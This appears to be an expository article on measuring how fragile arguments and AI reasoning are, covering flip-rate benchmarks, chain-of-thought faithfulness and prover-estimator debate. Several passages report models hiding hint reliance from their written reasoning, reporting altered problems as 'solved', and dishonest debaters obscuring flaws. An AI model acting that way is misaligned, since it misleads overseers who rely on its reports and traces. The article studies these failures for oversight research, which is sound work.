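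Probabilities are less sensitive to wording if the reader keeps them consistent. If p has a probability of 0.9 and its three parts are independent, each part needs a probability of about 0.965 to keep the combined probability at 0.9. A reader who gave every part 0.9 out of habit would get about 0.73 for the three together. The recommendation would then fall to 0.70, and the hospital would reject the drug even though only the punctuation had changed.

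Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar example from safety engineering, devised by Graydon and Holloway, in which a claim has two supports, one with 95% confidence and one with 50%. Averaging the supports gives the claim 72.5%. Replacing the strong support with ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, so the weak support has little effect on the result. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign should earn less confidence than the whole campaign. This is a fair reply if the assessor adjusts the numbers after every split, but an AI system that rates premises one at a time may not. Anyone comparing the scores of two arguments should therefore divide both into premises by the same procedure and publish the list of premises with each score.

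### Steps that are not deductive

Most AI-written advice contains steps that make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. The definition of an essential premise set does not work for such arguments. If the conclusion does not strictly follow from all the premises together, it fails to follow even with no premise removed, so the empty set is essential and the premise count is 0. The fragility index also gives a score of 0 to a trial that was never significant. But that score at least means the trial's result missed a threshold, whereas nearly every good scientific argument would have a premise count of 0.

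One remedy is to add the step as a premise. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) does this by turning patterns of everyday reasoning into "if … then" statements, so that the completed argument is formally valid. The evidence for p would then be two premises. The first is that one patient on the drug and nine on the placebo had heart attacks, and the second is that if a trial finds this, the drug works. Almost all the doubt is about the second premise, since the first is a matter of record.

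*Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* shows that one can in principle move all of an argument's uncertainty into its premises like this, but objects that the result does not reflect how people argue. Moving the uncertainty also makes the premise count uninformative. Each inductive step adds an indispensable "if … then" premise, so any argument whose conclusion depends on such a step has a count of 1, however good the evidence.

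Suppes allows the step from evidence to claim to be uncertain. If the evidence has a probability of at least b, and the claim has a probability of at least a given that evidence, then the claim's probability is at least a × b. If the pharmacist were 99% sure of the trial's records, and thought that such records made it 91% probable that the drug works, p would have a probability of at least 90%. This bound can be used to measure fragility by degree in arguments that have no meaningful premise count, though someone still has to supply the conditional probability, which is 91% in this example.

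### Laying out the decisions behind an answer

People disagree about which premises to start from on a question such as whether we should fear death, and a probability for each premise would mean little. Ye and colleagues built a system that makes a language model set out the decisions that lead to one defensible answer rather than another. They call the result a conceptual multiverse, after multiverse analysis of data.

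The system represents reasoning as a tree. At each decision, the user chooses between options that commit them to an assumption, a framing or a value. For example, when asked whether we should fear death, a user who first focuses on whether death deprives us of something valuable may end up at "yes, because it takes away everything we might have lived". A user who starts from the experience of facing mortality may instead conclude that death gives life its urgency, and that fearing it is a misunderstanding. Changing the first choice is enough to flip the answer in this example. The philosophy trees contain 60 decisions and 140 answers on average.

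Three AI agents produce each tree in a loop:

1. **Generate.** One agent writes the whole tree as a computer program, following guidance for the subject.
2. **Check.** A second agent has a language model apply six tests to the tree.
3. **Repair.** A third agent reads the report on each decision and rewrites the parts that failed.

The tests largely match the rules for a good list of forks. Each step must have a clear effect and do exactly what its option says. The options at a decision must differ from one another, include every plausible choice, and not contradict the user's earlier choices. Each question should follow naturally from the last. Repairs can cause new failures. For example, an agent that makes a vague step more precise may make it do more than the user agreed to.

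Ye and colleagues adjusted the system with help from a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet. Afterwards, the tests matched the experts' verdicts on 91% of a separate set of written cases. But each subject had only one expert, who had already helped shape the tests, so the figure does not show that a second philosopher would agree with the first. The generator and the checker also run on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the checker could easily miss the same things as the generator. In data analysis, whole groups of AI agents overlooked the same option.

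Fifteen students then tried the system, five in each subject. The philosophy students developed a position with ChatGPT, wrote a short essay and explored the tree for their question, and all five then revised their essays. One had argued that being identical differs from being indistinguishable, and reversed that answer. Another still held that a perfectly predictable person can make genuine choices, but now required the person to deliberate first. The second group decided how an AI assistant should respond to controversial or risky requests, first by ranking four sample answers and then by using the tree. One found that a single flawed assumption early in the tree had spoiled every answer below it. The poetry students collected material for a poem. Four of the five said they had learned something about poetry from the tree, and none said so of ChatGPT.

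Some students found the trees hard to use. One philosophy student called theirs "overwhelming", and another worried about losing sight of the original question. Of the five who assessed requests to an AI assistant, three became more confident in their judgements and two became less confident. Lower confidence could be an improvement if the first judgement was fragile, but the study provided no way to check this.

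Every student used the ordinary method first and the tree second, so the revisions reflect extra time and a second attempt as well as the tree. Ye and colleagues relied on the students' own accounts of what had changed and why, and did not grade the essays against an outside standard. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that they could not separate the effects of generating, checking and displaying the tree. The study gives some evidence that people can use such a tree to find assumptions they had missed, but it did not test whether they became better at judging which answers to trust.

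A tree also doesn't supply a fragility score by itself. Its share of "yes" answers depends partly on which branches the generator chose to develop, much as near-duplicate specifications distort a survival rate. Counting the decisions a user must change to reverse an answer would avoid that problem, but the count would still depend on how decisions are split or merged. And because the system builds the tree's answers from explicit decisions, the tree can't show how ChatGPT, or any other model, reached an answer of its own.

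## What happens when an AI's premises or reasoning steps are changed

Researchers can get some idea of how a language model reached its answer by changing something in the prompt, asking again, and recording whether the answer differs. The flip rate is the share of test cases in which the answer changes. Whether a high flip rate is good or bad depends on what the researchers changed in the prompt.

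### Edits that should and should not flip an answer

Suppose the hospital gives an AI system the memo's four premises and the standing rule, and asks whether to adopt the drug. The correct answer is "adopt". Some edits to the premises should leave that answer unchanged, and others should reverse it.

| Edit | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Give the hospital a different name | Adopt |
| Add that the hospital has a new car park | Adopt |
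| Delete s, the maker's reputation | Adopt |
| Delete q, since r is enough | Adopt |
| Delete p | Do not adopt |
| Delete both q and r | Do not adopt |
| Replace p with "a trial shows that the drug does not work" | Do not adopt |

The first four edits test invariance, so the ideal flip rate on them is 0%. The last three test sensitivity, so the ideal rate is 100%. An overseer needs both rates to interpret either one. A system that recommended the drug whatever the premises were would score 0% on the first four edits, and an overseer who ran only those would think it perfectly robust. Its score of 0% on the last three would reveal that it ignores the premises. A system that tossed a coin would change its answer about half the time on both sets.

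Someone has to decide the correct answers before the test, and people can disagree about them. Deleting q, for example, is harmless under the hospital's rule but not under the 0.8 threshold. Most researchers avoid such disputes by using school mathematics or logic puzzles, where a program can calculate the right answer to every version. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about open-ended advice.

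### Rewording a mathematics problem

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) wrote one variant of each of 677 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics questions. They replaced the characters' names in 341 problems and wrote the numbers differently in the other 336, for example "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but failed the variant.

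| Model | Flip rate, all variants | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Random variation between runs cannot easily explain these rates, because the researchers had each model always choose its most probable next token. But the rates include only cases where a model solved the original problem and failed the variant. A model may also have solved some variants after failing the originals, so its overall accuracy could have fallen by less than its flip rate.

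Han and colleagues then looked inside the networks for the source of the flips. They reran 60 flipped problems per model, replacing the network's internal activity at one layer at a time with its activity on the original wording. This restored the correct answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, three for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The same kind of flip can evidently have different causes in different models, and a flip rate does not distinguish between them.

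All three are small models from 2023 and 2024. The best-known test of this type, GSM-Symbolic, is also from 2024. To build it, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell across 25 models, which they took as a sign that language models were limited in logical reasoning.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. Once they accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent tests, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for that removed the effect in four of the eight. When the researchers asked the models to write a short program instead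 of doing the sums in words, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect, so much of what looked like fragile reasoning was probably weak arithmetic.

Długosz and colleagues tested only models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, none newer than those in the original study. In a preliminary experiment, *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested more recent models on GSM-Symbolic and still found lower accuracy for all of them.

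Stronger models handle rewording better. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests. Six kinds of edit left the correct answer unchanged: paraphrases, misspellings, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, and instructions that conflicted with the task. Each had five levels of severity, and a model "collapsed" at the lowest level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited problems. The stronger of the four models withstood changes to wording and layout. Gemini 2.5 Flash also withstood irrelevant sentences and padding, while GPT-4o mini collapsed on them. All four collapsed when given conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the problem's method.

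In one experiment, by contrast, the models that were better at the task were less robust to changes in its content. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, asked four models to count the items in lists that had clear separators and no duplicates, and differed only in whether the items were cities, chemicals, names, addresses, phone numbers or emojis. OpenAI's o3 was 41 percentage points more accurate on the easiest category than on the hardest. The gap was about 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The better models' larger gaps may partly be an effect of the measure, since a model that could not count anything would have a gap of zero. But o3's gap also tended to widen when the researchers raised its reasoning effort, although its accuracy hardly changed.

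### Changing the logic but keeping the answer

Changing a problem's reasoning while keeping its answer is a harder test than renaming a character, which leaves the reasoning intact. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, translated logic problems into symbols and altered one operator at a time, for example by turning "or" into "and", or moving the blue book from the right of the yellow book to its left. They kept an edit only if a solver confirmed that the correct answer was unchanged. A language model then translated the edited statement back into English.

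One study tested seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that edits changed individual answers while barely changing average accuracy. On FOLIO, a set of problems in first-order logic, one edit changed the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, from 81.2% to 82.1%. Yet 11 of its answers to the 68 edited problems (16%) flipped, six from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. Because these gains and losses nearly cancelled out, accuracy alone would suggest that the edits had no effect.

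High accuracy did not guarantee stability. On questions from a law school admission test, Qwen3-4B scored about 85% before the edit and 83% after it, but 18% of its answers to edited problems flipped. On puzzles about putting objects in order, its flip rate was only 2% to 4%. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, flipped on 41% of the edited FOLIO problems. With more computation per problem, the rate fell to 3%. That drop could reflect better reasoning, but a model that kept giving the same wrong answers would also have a low flip rate.

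### Asking an ethical question in different ways

Two people who ask the same ethical question should presumably get the same advice, even though the question may have no agreed answer. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested whether 23 models meet this standard on 14 dilemmas, such as whether to steal to pay for medical care. It worded each proposal in four ways: the person should take the action; the person should not take the action; the goal is worth pursuing even if it means taking the action; and the goal is not worth pursuing if it means taking the action. Each model responded to every wording about 30 times, agreeing or disagreeing each time.

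A model counts as endorsing the theft if it agrees that someone should steal or disagrees that they should not. For each dilemma, the score is the highest endorsement rate across the four wordings minus the lowest. A model whose endorsement rates ranged from 30% to 90% of runs would score 0.6.

The average score was 0.52. Small open models averaged 0.81, while American and Chinese commercial models both averaged 0.36. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. The open model OLMo 3 7B had the maximum of 1.00. Letting a model reason first sometimes improved its score. Grok 4.1's fell from 0.48 to 0.23, but other families improved less.

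Most of the difference between small and commercial models came from the wordings that contained "not". The table compares the average endorsement rates with those of an imaginary model that disagrees with everything.

| Wording | American commercial | Chinese commercial | Small open | Always disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 25% | 31% | 29% | 0% |
| Should not do it | 40% | 27% | 80% | 100% |
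| Goal even if it means doing it | 34% | 34% | 46% | 0% |
| Not the goal if it means doing it | 61% | 49% | 97% | 100% |

Elkins and Chun conclude that the small models attend to "rob the store" and overlook the "not", and they describe these models as effectively endorsing the robbery. The last column suggests that some of them may instead disagree with any proposal that mentions a robbery, which would be less alarming. Such a model would get the maximum fragility score without ever having favoured a robbery. It would still be useless as an adviser, because it would give the same answer whether the proposal was to rob the store or not to rob it.

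It can also be consistent to disagree with both "should" and "should not" claims. A person who thinks early withdrawals from retirement savings are a matter of taste can reject both the claim that a customer should make one and the claim that the customer should not. The scoring treats this as a reversal. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that wordings they treat as logically equivalent may differ in what they imply. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would actually reverse its advice.

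### Deleting or contradicting a premise

The tests so far reward a model for keeping its answer. *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation* (Bao and Fu, 2026) includes edits that should change the answer. Its problems contain chains of rules, such as "if Anne is green, she is cold" and "if Anne is cold, she is rough", continuing through "young" to "nice". Bao and Fu trained three small models on 80 unedited examples, then tested them on edited ones with true-or-false questions.

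| Edit | BERT | Qwen2-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a redundant rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrite a rule in one equivalent form | 99–100% | 95–100% | 100% |
| Combine two to five such rewrites | 100% | 65% | 99% |
| Delete an essential rule | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Add a contradictory fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models' near-perfect results on the first three rows are misleading as evidence of robustness, and the fifth row suggests why. Bao and Fu call 25% "near-chance", but guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so a model that scores 25% must be systematically wrong. They attribute this to the models often behaving as if the deleted rule were still there, completing a pattern they had learned in training. A model that repeated its answers to the unedited problems would produce much the same results, with full marks wherever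 the answer should stay the same and very low marks wherever it should change.

The 0% for contradictions is harder to interpret. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so answering "true" is defensible. The benchmark instead counts the more cautious response, withholding the conclusion, as correct. The result shows that the models did not do this, but the score depends on which response counts as correct.

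These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and Bao and Fu trained them on a narrow task. Thatikonda and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in larger, general-purpose models. They compared single edits to FOLIO problems that changed the correct answer with single edits that didn't. Gemma 3 27B scored 3.6 percentage points higher after edits that preserved the answer, but 23.3 points lower after edits that changed it. It gave the old answer in 27.5% of the problems whose answer had changed. Across models, this rate ranged from 15.9% for Qwen3-4B to 42.0% for Llama 3 8B.

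One explanation is that the models had seen these public problems in training and memorized the answers. Another is that they reasoned badly and sometimes reached the old answer by chance. Qwen3-4B's results suggest the second, because it lost 22.7 points while repeating the old answer less often than any other model. On the ordering puzzles, it repeated the old answer in only 3.4% of cases.

When a model gets a changed version of a famous puzzle wrong, memory is a more natural explanation. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door doubles the contestant's chance of winning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. A hospital's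 AI system could make a similar mistake by recommending a well-known drug because most documents about the drug recommend it, even when the hospital's own premises imply that it shouldn't be used.

### Noticing an impossible premise and answering anyway

Some changes to a premise leave a problem with no answer, so the right response is to refuse the question. Golsefid tested four models on such problems. All four did badly when a premise was impossible, typically calculating a number instead of rejecting the premise. They were reliable when a problem left out essential information or cited invented evidence, so the weakness was specific to impossible premises that looked like ordinary data.

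Newer models are much better at noticing flawed premises, though the results depend on how they report an objection. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable problem and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. For example, the data for one beam imply that its left end rises by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that end moving down by 2.84 mm. Yang and Wang checked every answer with two independent methods. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

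The researchers also set 25 separate solvable problems to measure ability. The table gives a selection of the first results.

| Model | Solvable problems solved, of 25 | Impossible problems rejected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 |

GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many impossible ones, so a model's skill at solving problems does not ensure that it checks them. The last row again shows why both kinds of test are necessary. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems but also 14 of the solvable counterparts. Its only objection each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

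Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In all 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it quietly or openly corrected the problem, solved the corrected version, and reported the original as "solved". In the beam problem, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the stated model, then ignored the reading. A program that read only the status would miss this conflict, though an engineer who read the whole reply would learn of it. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured part of the answer. Sonnet 5 instead made the right check but drew the wrong conclusion in 14 of the 30 cases, for instance by treating the gauge as proof that the beam had stayed down.

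A flip rate based on the status would count all these replies as ignoring the changed premise, although some of the models had recognised it. Yang and Wang tested this by replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 under the original format at about the same time. Opus 4.8 rose from 9 to 30. However, under the new format Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 30 solvable counterparts instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29.

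The figure of 12 for Opus 5 should be treated with caution, because the model rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the same prompts. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the company had changed the model since those runs or whether its answers varied more than the three runs had shown. Before attributing a changed answer to an edit, researchers should ask the unedited question several times to measure how often the answer changes without one.

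### Corrupting the steps of a solution

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These steps act as premises for the final answer, so researchers can edit them too. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They corrupted the solution in five ways, with 100 problems for each:

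- **Wrong calculation**: they changed the result of one sum, for example to 3 + 4 = 8.
- **Changed units**: they converted a correct intermediate result, for example from minutes to seconds.
- **False authority**: they added that the problem's author believed an incorrect equation, next to the correct one.
- **Skipped steps**: they removed some steps and asked for the answer immediately.
- **Extra steps**: they mixed irrelevant remarks into a correct solution.

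The correct final answer stays the same in every case because the original question doesn't change. The robustness score is a model's accuracy after the corrupted beginning divided by its accuracy after the correct one. Ministral 3B, the smallest model, solved 80% of problems after a correct beginning and 22% after one with a wrong calculation, so it scored 0.22 ÷ 0.80 = 0.275.

| Corruption | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
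|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Changed units | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| False authority | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Skipped steps | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extra steps | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wrong calculations affected larger models far less than smaller ones. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.19 in the score. The rise was 0.07 for changed units, about 0.03 for false authority and skipped steps, and under 0.01 for extra steps, which had little effect even on small models. These slopes are rough because several companies do not publish the size of their models, so Aravindan and Kejriwal had to use estimates. With 100 problems per corruption, a difference of a few points between two large models could also be due to chance.

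The results for changed units need particular caution because, as Aravindan and Kejriwal point out, many of the questions do not specify a unit. If a question asks "How long will it take?", an answer in seconds may be correct even though the answer key is in minutes.

The models' replies are more informative than the scores. In one problem, a boy has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half away. Given the false equation 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong figure a typo and recalculated it. Mistral Large said it would review the solution for mistakes, then used the right figure without identifying the error. Ministral 8B never adopted the false equation attributed to a problem's author, but after reading it, reinterpreted the whole question and got it wrong.

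A high score on this test means the answer did not follow the corrupted text. That is desirable when the text comes from another source, such as an AI system earlier in a chain. Aravindan and Kejriwal took their solutions from the dataset, so the test measures how well a model handles another author's mistakes, not how it uses steps it has written itself.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

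An overseer may read a model's own trace to find out why it gave an answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a trace as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. If important steps can change without affecting the answer, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Some researchers have trained models to be less robust to changes in their stated reasons, so that their answers would depend on those reasons. Such a model would get a lower score in *Fragile Thoughts*.

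The difficulty is that a model has two routes to an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) writes them as P → C → A, in which the prompt P shapes the chain of thought C, which in turn shapes the answer A, and P → A, a shortcut that bypasses the written reasoning. The paper uses two conditions to tell the routes apart:

1. **Sufficiency**: the trace determines the answer. Once someone knows the trace, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer, or in symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
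2. **Necessity**: the model actually uses the trace and does not answer from the prompt directly.

The hospital memo could meet the first condition, because its premises are enough for a reader to work out the recommendation, and still fail the second. Suppose the prompt mentioned that some of the hospital's doctors already prescribe the drug, and the AI system recommended it for that reason. Deleting p from the memo would then show what the text depends on, but not what led the system to its recommendation. To find that out, a researcher would have to remove the remark about the doctors from the prompt and see whether the recommendation changed.

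Researchers have run experiments of this type since 2023. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises two of them, by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025). Both studies put hints in the prompt and found that language models often based their answers on a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. In those cases, an overseer who checked every written step would not have seen that the answer depended on the hint.

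Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes into them, or paraphrased them, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model may not have needed the rest of the trace. If it stays the same after paraphrasing, the exact words probably carried no hidden information. Such tests gave evidence that traces could be unfaithful, especially in larger models. This makes the results by model size in *Fragile Thoughts* harder to interpret, because a large model might resist a wrong calculation either by checking it or by not needing the written steps.

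The result is also ambiguous when a planted mistake leaves the answer unchanged. The model may have ignored the trace, or it may have read the mistake and corrected it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites evidence for both, including a 2025 finding that models correct errors in their reasoning without mentioning them. A model that does this is still using the trace, though not in the way a reader would assume.

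Later models trained specifically to reason before they answer have produced mixed results. One study cited in *Lie to Me* found three of them, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than their counterparts without such training. That study used only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Boppana and colleagues (2026), however, found that reasoning is often "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Editing those later steps would not change the answer, however important they looked.

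Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) noted that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to perform well. A strong model can probably solve grade-school math problems without writing anything down, so a test on GSM8K will tend to understate how much it relies on its trace for harder problems. An overseer should therefore measure faithfulness on tasks as hard as the ones in question.

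A faithful trace can still be wrong, and a trace can lead to the right answer without being a valid argument for it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) treats the correctness of an answer and the validity of its trace as separate questions, partly because developers often reward a trace in training for ending in the correct answer, without grading the steps. Thatikonda and colleagues saw signs of a gap between the two in a small sample of Qwen3-4B's replies to law school questions. Another language model judged that the reasoning supported the final answer in 87.5% of these replies before any edits but in only 62.5% after three edits, although Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the full set had barely fallen.

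### How much a single sentence matters

Most faithfulness tests assess a whole reply, but an overseer with limited time would rather know which sentence to check. *Thought Anchors* (2025) estimates how much each sentence in a model's trace affects the answer by resampling. The researchers have the model replace a sentence with a different one and continue to an answer. They repeat this many times and compare the distribution of answers with the distribution when the original sentence is kept. The larger the difference, the more the sentence matters.

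Resampling avoids one weakness of planted errors. A model may react to the strangeness of a planted step such as 40 − 7 = 89. With resampling, the model writes the replacement itself, so the new trace could have arisen naturally.

In two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than sentences that performed a calculation or recalled a fact. In the hospital's case, the most influential sentence might be "I should check whether our patients resemble the trial's" rather than the arithmetic on heart attacks. A pharmacist who checked only the figures could miss the decision that shaped the recommendation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares how important reasoning steps appear with how important they are.

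A sentence can have a low score even when the answer depends on the fact it states. If the model would restate that fact two lines later, replacing the first statement changes little. Premises q and r can likewise substitute for each other. To find out whether the answer depends on a fact, a researcher would have to remove every sentence that states it and prevent the model from writing it again.

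## A debate protocol that rejects unstable arguments

An overseer who doesn't have time to check every step of an argument could have a second AI system look for a weak step. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. If one system defended the hospital memo, its opponent might challenge p, then the number of heart attacks in the trial, then the diagnosis of one patient. The judge would only have to read that patient's record. Irving and colleagues proved that such debates could settle questions far too large for the judge to check directly, provided the debaters had unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it.

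### Hiding a flaw among true claims

Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

If the number were not prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root. The dishonest debater splits the candidate factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Of these claims, 999 are true. The opponent knows that one is false but can only guess which, and a wrong guess leaves it disputing a true claim. Even if the opponent guesses correctly, the dishonest debater can split that range into 1,000 smaller ones.

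The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters. A judge can't side with an opponent who says "one of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which", because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct proof. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists solving the problem among the things needed before debate can help make advanced AI safe. A protocol from 2024 avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument, but this loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

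### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a protocol in which the opponent, called the estimator, only has to state how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, who made the argument, has to show where those estimates are wrong.

1. The prover answers the question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and the prover earns a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
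2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on the answers to earlier ones.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule determines whether the current claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
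5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong. This becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last claim, and the prover gains or loses in the same way.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gave the current claim a probability of 90% and the prover says this is too high. The prover gains 0.9 times the round's stake if the draw makes the claim false and loses 0.1 times the stake if the draw makes it true. If the subclaims' probabilities also imply 90%, the prover gains nothing on average, but if they imply only 50%, it gains an average of 0.4 times the stake. An estimator that lies about the main claim must therefore either contradict itself or keep lying until the human judges the last claim.

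The estimator can now answer the false claim about the prime number. It assigns a probability near zero to the number being prime, and a 99.9% probability to each range containing no factor. These estimates are consistent because the estimator can specify that exactly one range contains a factor. The prover can't identify that range either. Whichever range it picks, the estimate is probably off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover can gain almost nothing.

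### Defining ρ-stability

A dishonest estimator can use the same defence against a correct argument. If a true claim depends on 1,000 steps all being right, the estimator can call the claim false and put a 0.1% doubt on every step. The honest prover could detect that the main estimate was wrong but could only point to tiny errors in the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee the honest prover a reward only if small errors in the subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the main claim.

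Let z₁, …, z_q be the correct answers to the q subclaims, and let f be the rule that turns them into an answer to the main claim. The rule is ρ-stable at z if, for every ε and every way of drawing random answers Z₁, …, Z_q in which each P(Zᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε,

P(f(Z) ≠ f(z)) ≤ ρε.

The errors may occur in any combination, so the definition covers the worst case. A larger ρ means a more fragile argument.

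Suppose a claim counts as true if more than half of 12 studies support it, and eight do. Overturning it takes errors in at least two of the eight. If each has an error with probability at most ε, the expected number of errors is at most 8ε, so the probability of two or more is at most 8ε ÷ 2 = 4ε. The probability can reach 4ε if errors occur exactly two at a time, with every pair of the eight equally likely, so ρ = 4.

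If a claim needs all q of its subclaims, one error is enough to flip it. Suppes's limit for such conclusions therefore applies, and the probability of a flip can reach qε. This makes ρ = q, so a claim with 12 subclaims has ρ = 12.

The hospital memo has ρ = 2, which equals the sum of its premises' degrees of essentialness. Its recommendation fails if p is false or if q and r are both false, and each of these two cases has a probability of at most ε.

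Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in this definition in their July 2026 revision. The first version defined stability by conditional probabilities, meaning each subclaim's chance of being wrong given the answers to earlier ones. The revision uses marginal probabilities, meaning each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong. If every conditional probability of error is at most ε, errors cannot cluster, because a second error remains unlikely after the first. With the 12 studies and ε at 10%, the majority would then flip at most 19% of the time, but it can flip 40% of the time if only the marginal probabilities are limited to 10%. The original definition's guarantee was too weak because a dishonest estimator can cluster its errors deliberately.

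### What an honest prover can earn

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about the prover's total reward, V. In both, d is the debate's depth, the number of times the prover splits a claim.

- **Completeness**: if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and each split is ρ-stable, the prover can guarantee itself an expected reward of E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness**: for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power and keeps the prover's average reward to E[V] ≤ P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The margin η shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power.

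Completeness holds because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, the starting reward is 1/256, and the stakes rise from 1/64 to 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" but the estimator gives it only 60%. This lie lowers the prover's expected starting reward by 0.4/256. To remain consistent, the estimator must be wrong by at least 0.1 about some subclaim. That is a quarter of the original error, but the next stake is four times as large, so the error is worth as much to the prover. By the end of the debate, the prover has won back at least 0.4/64, four times what it lost from the lie.

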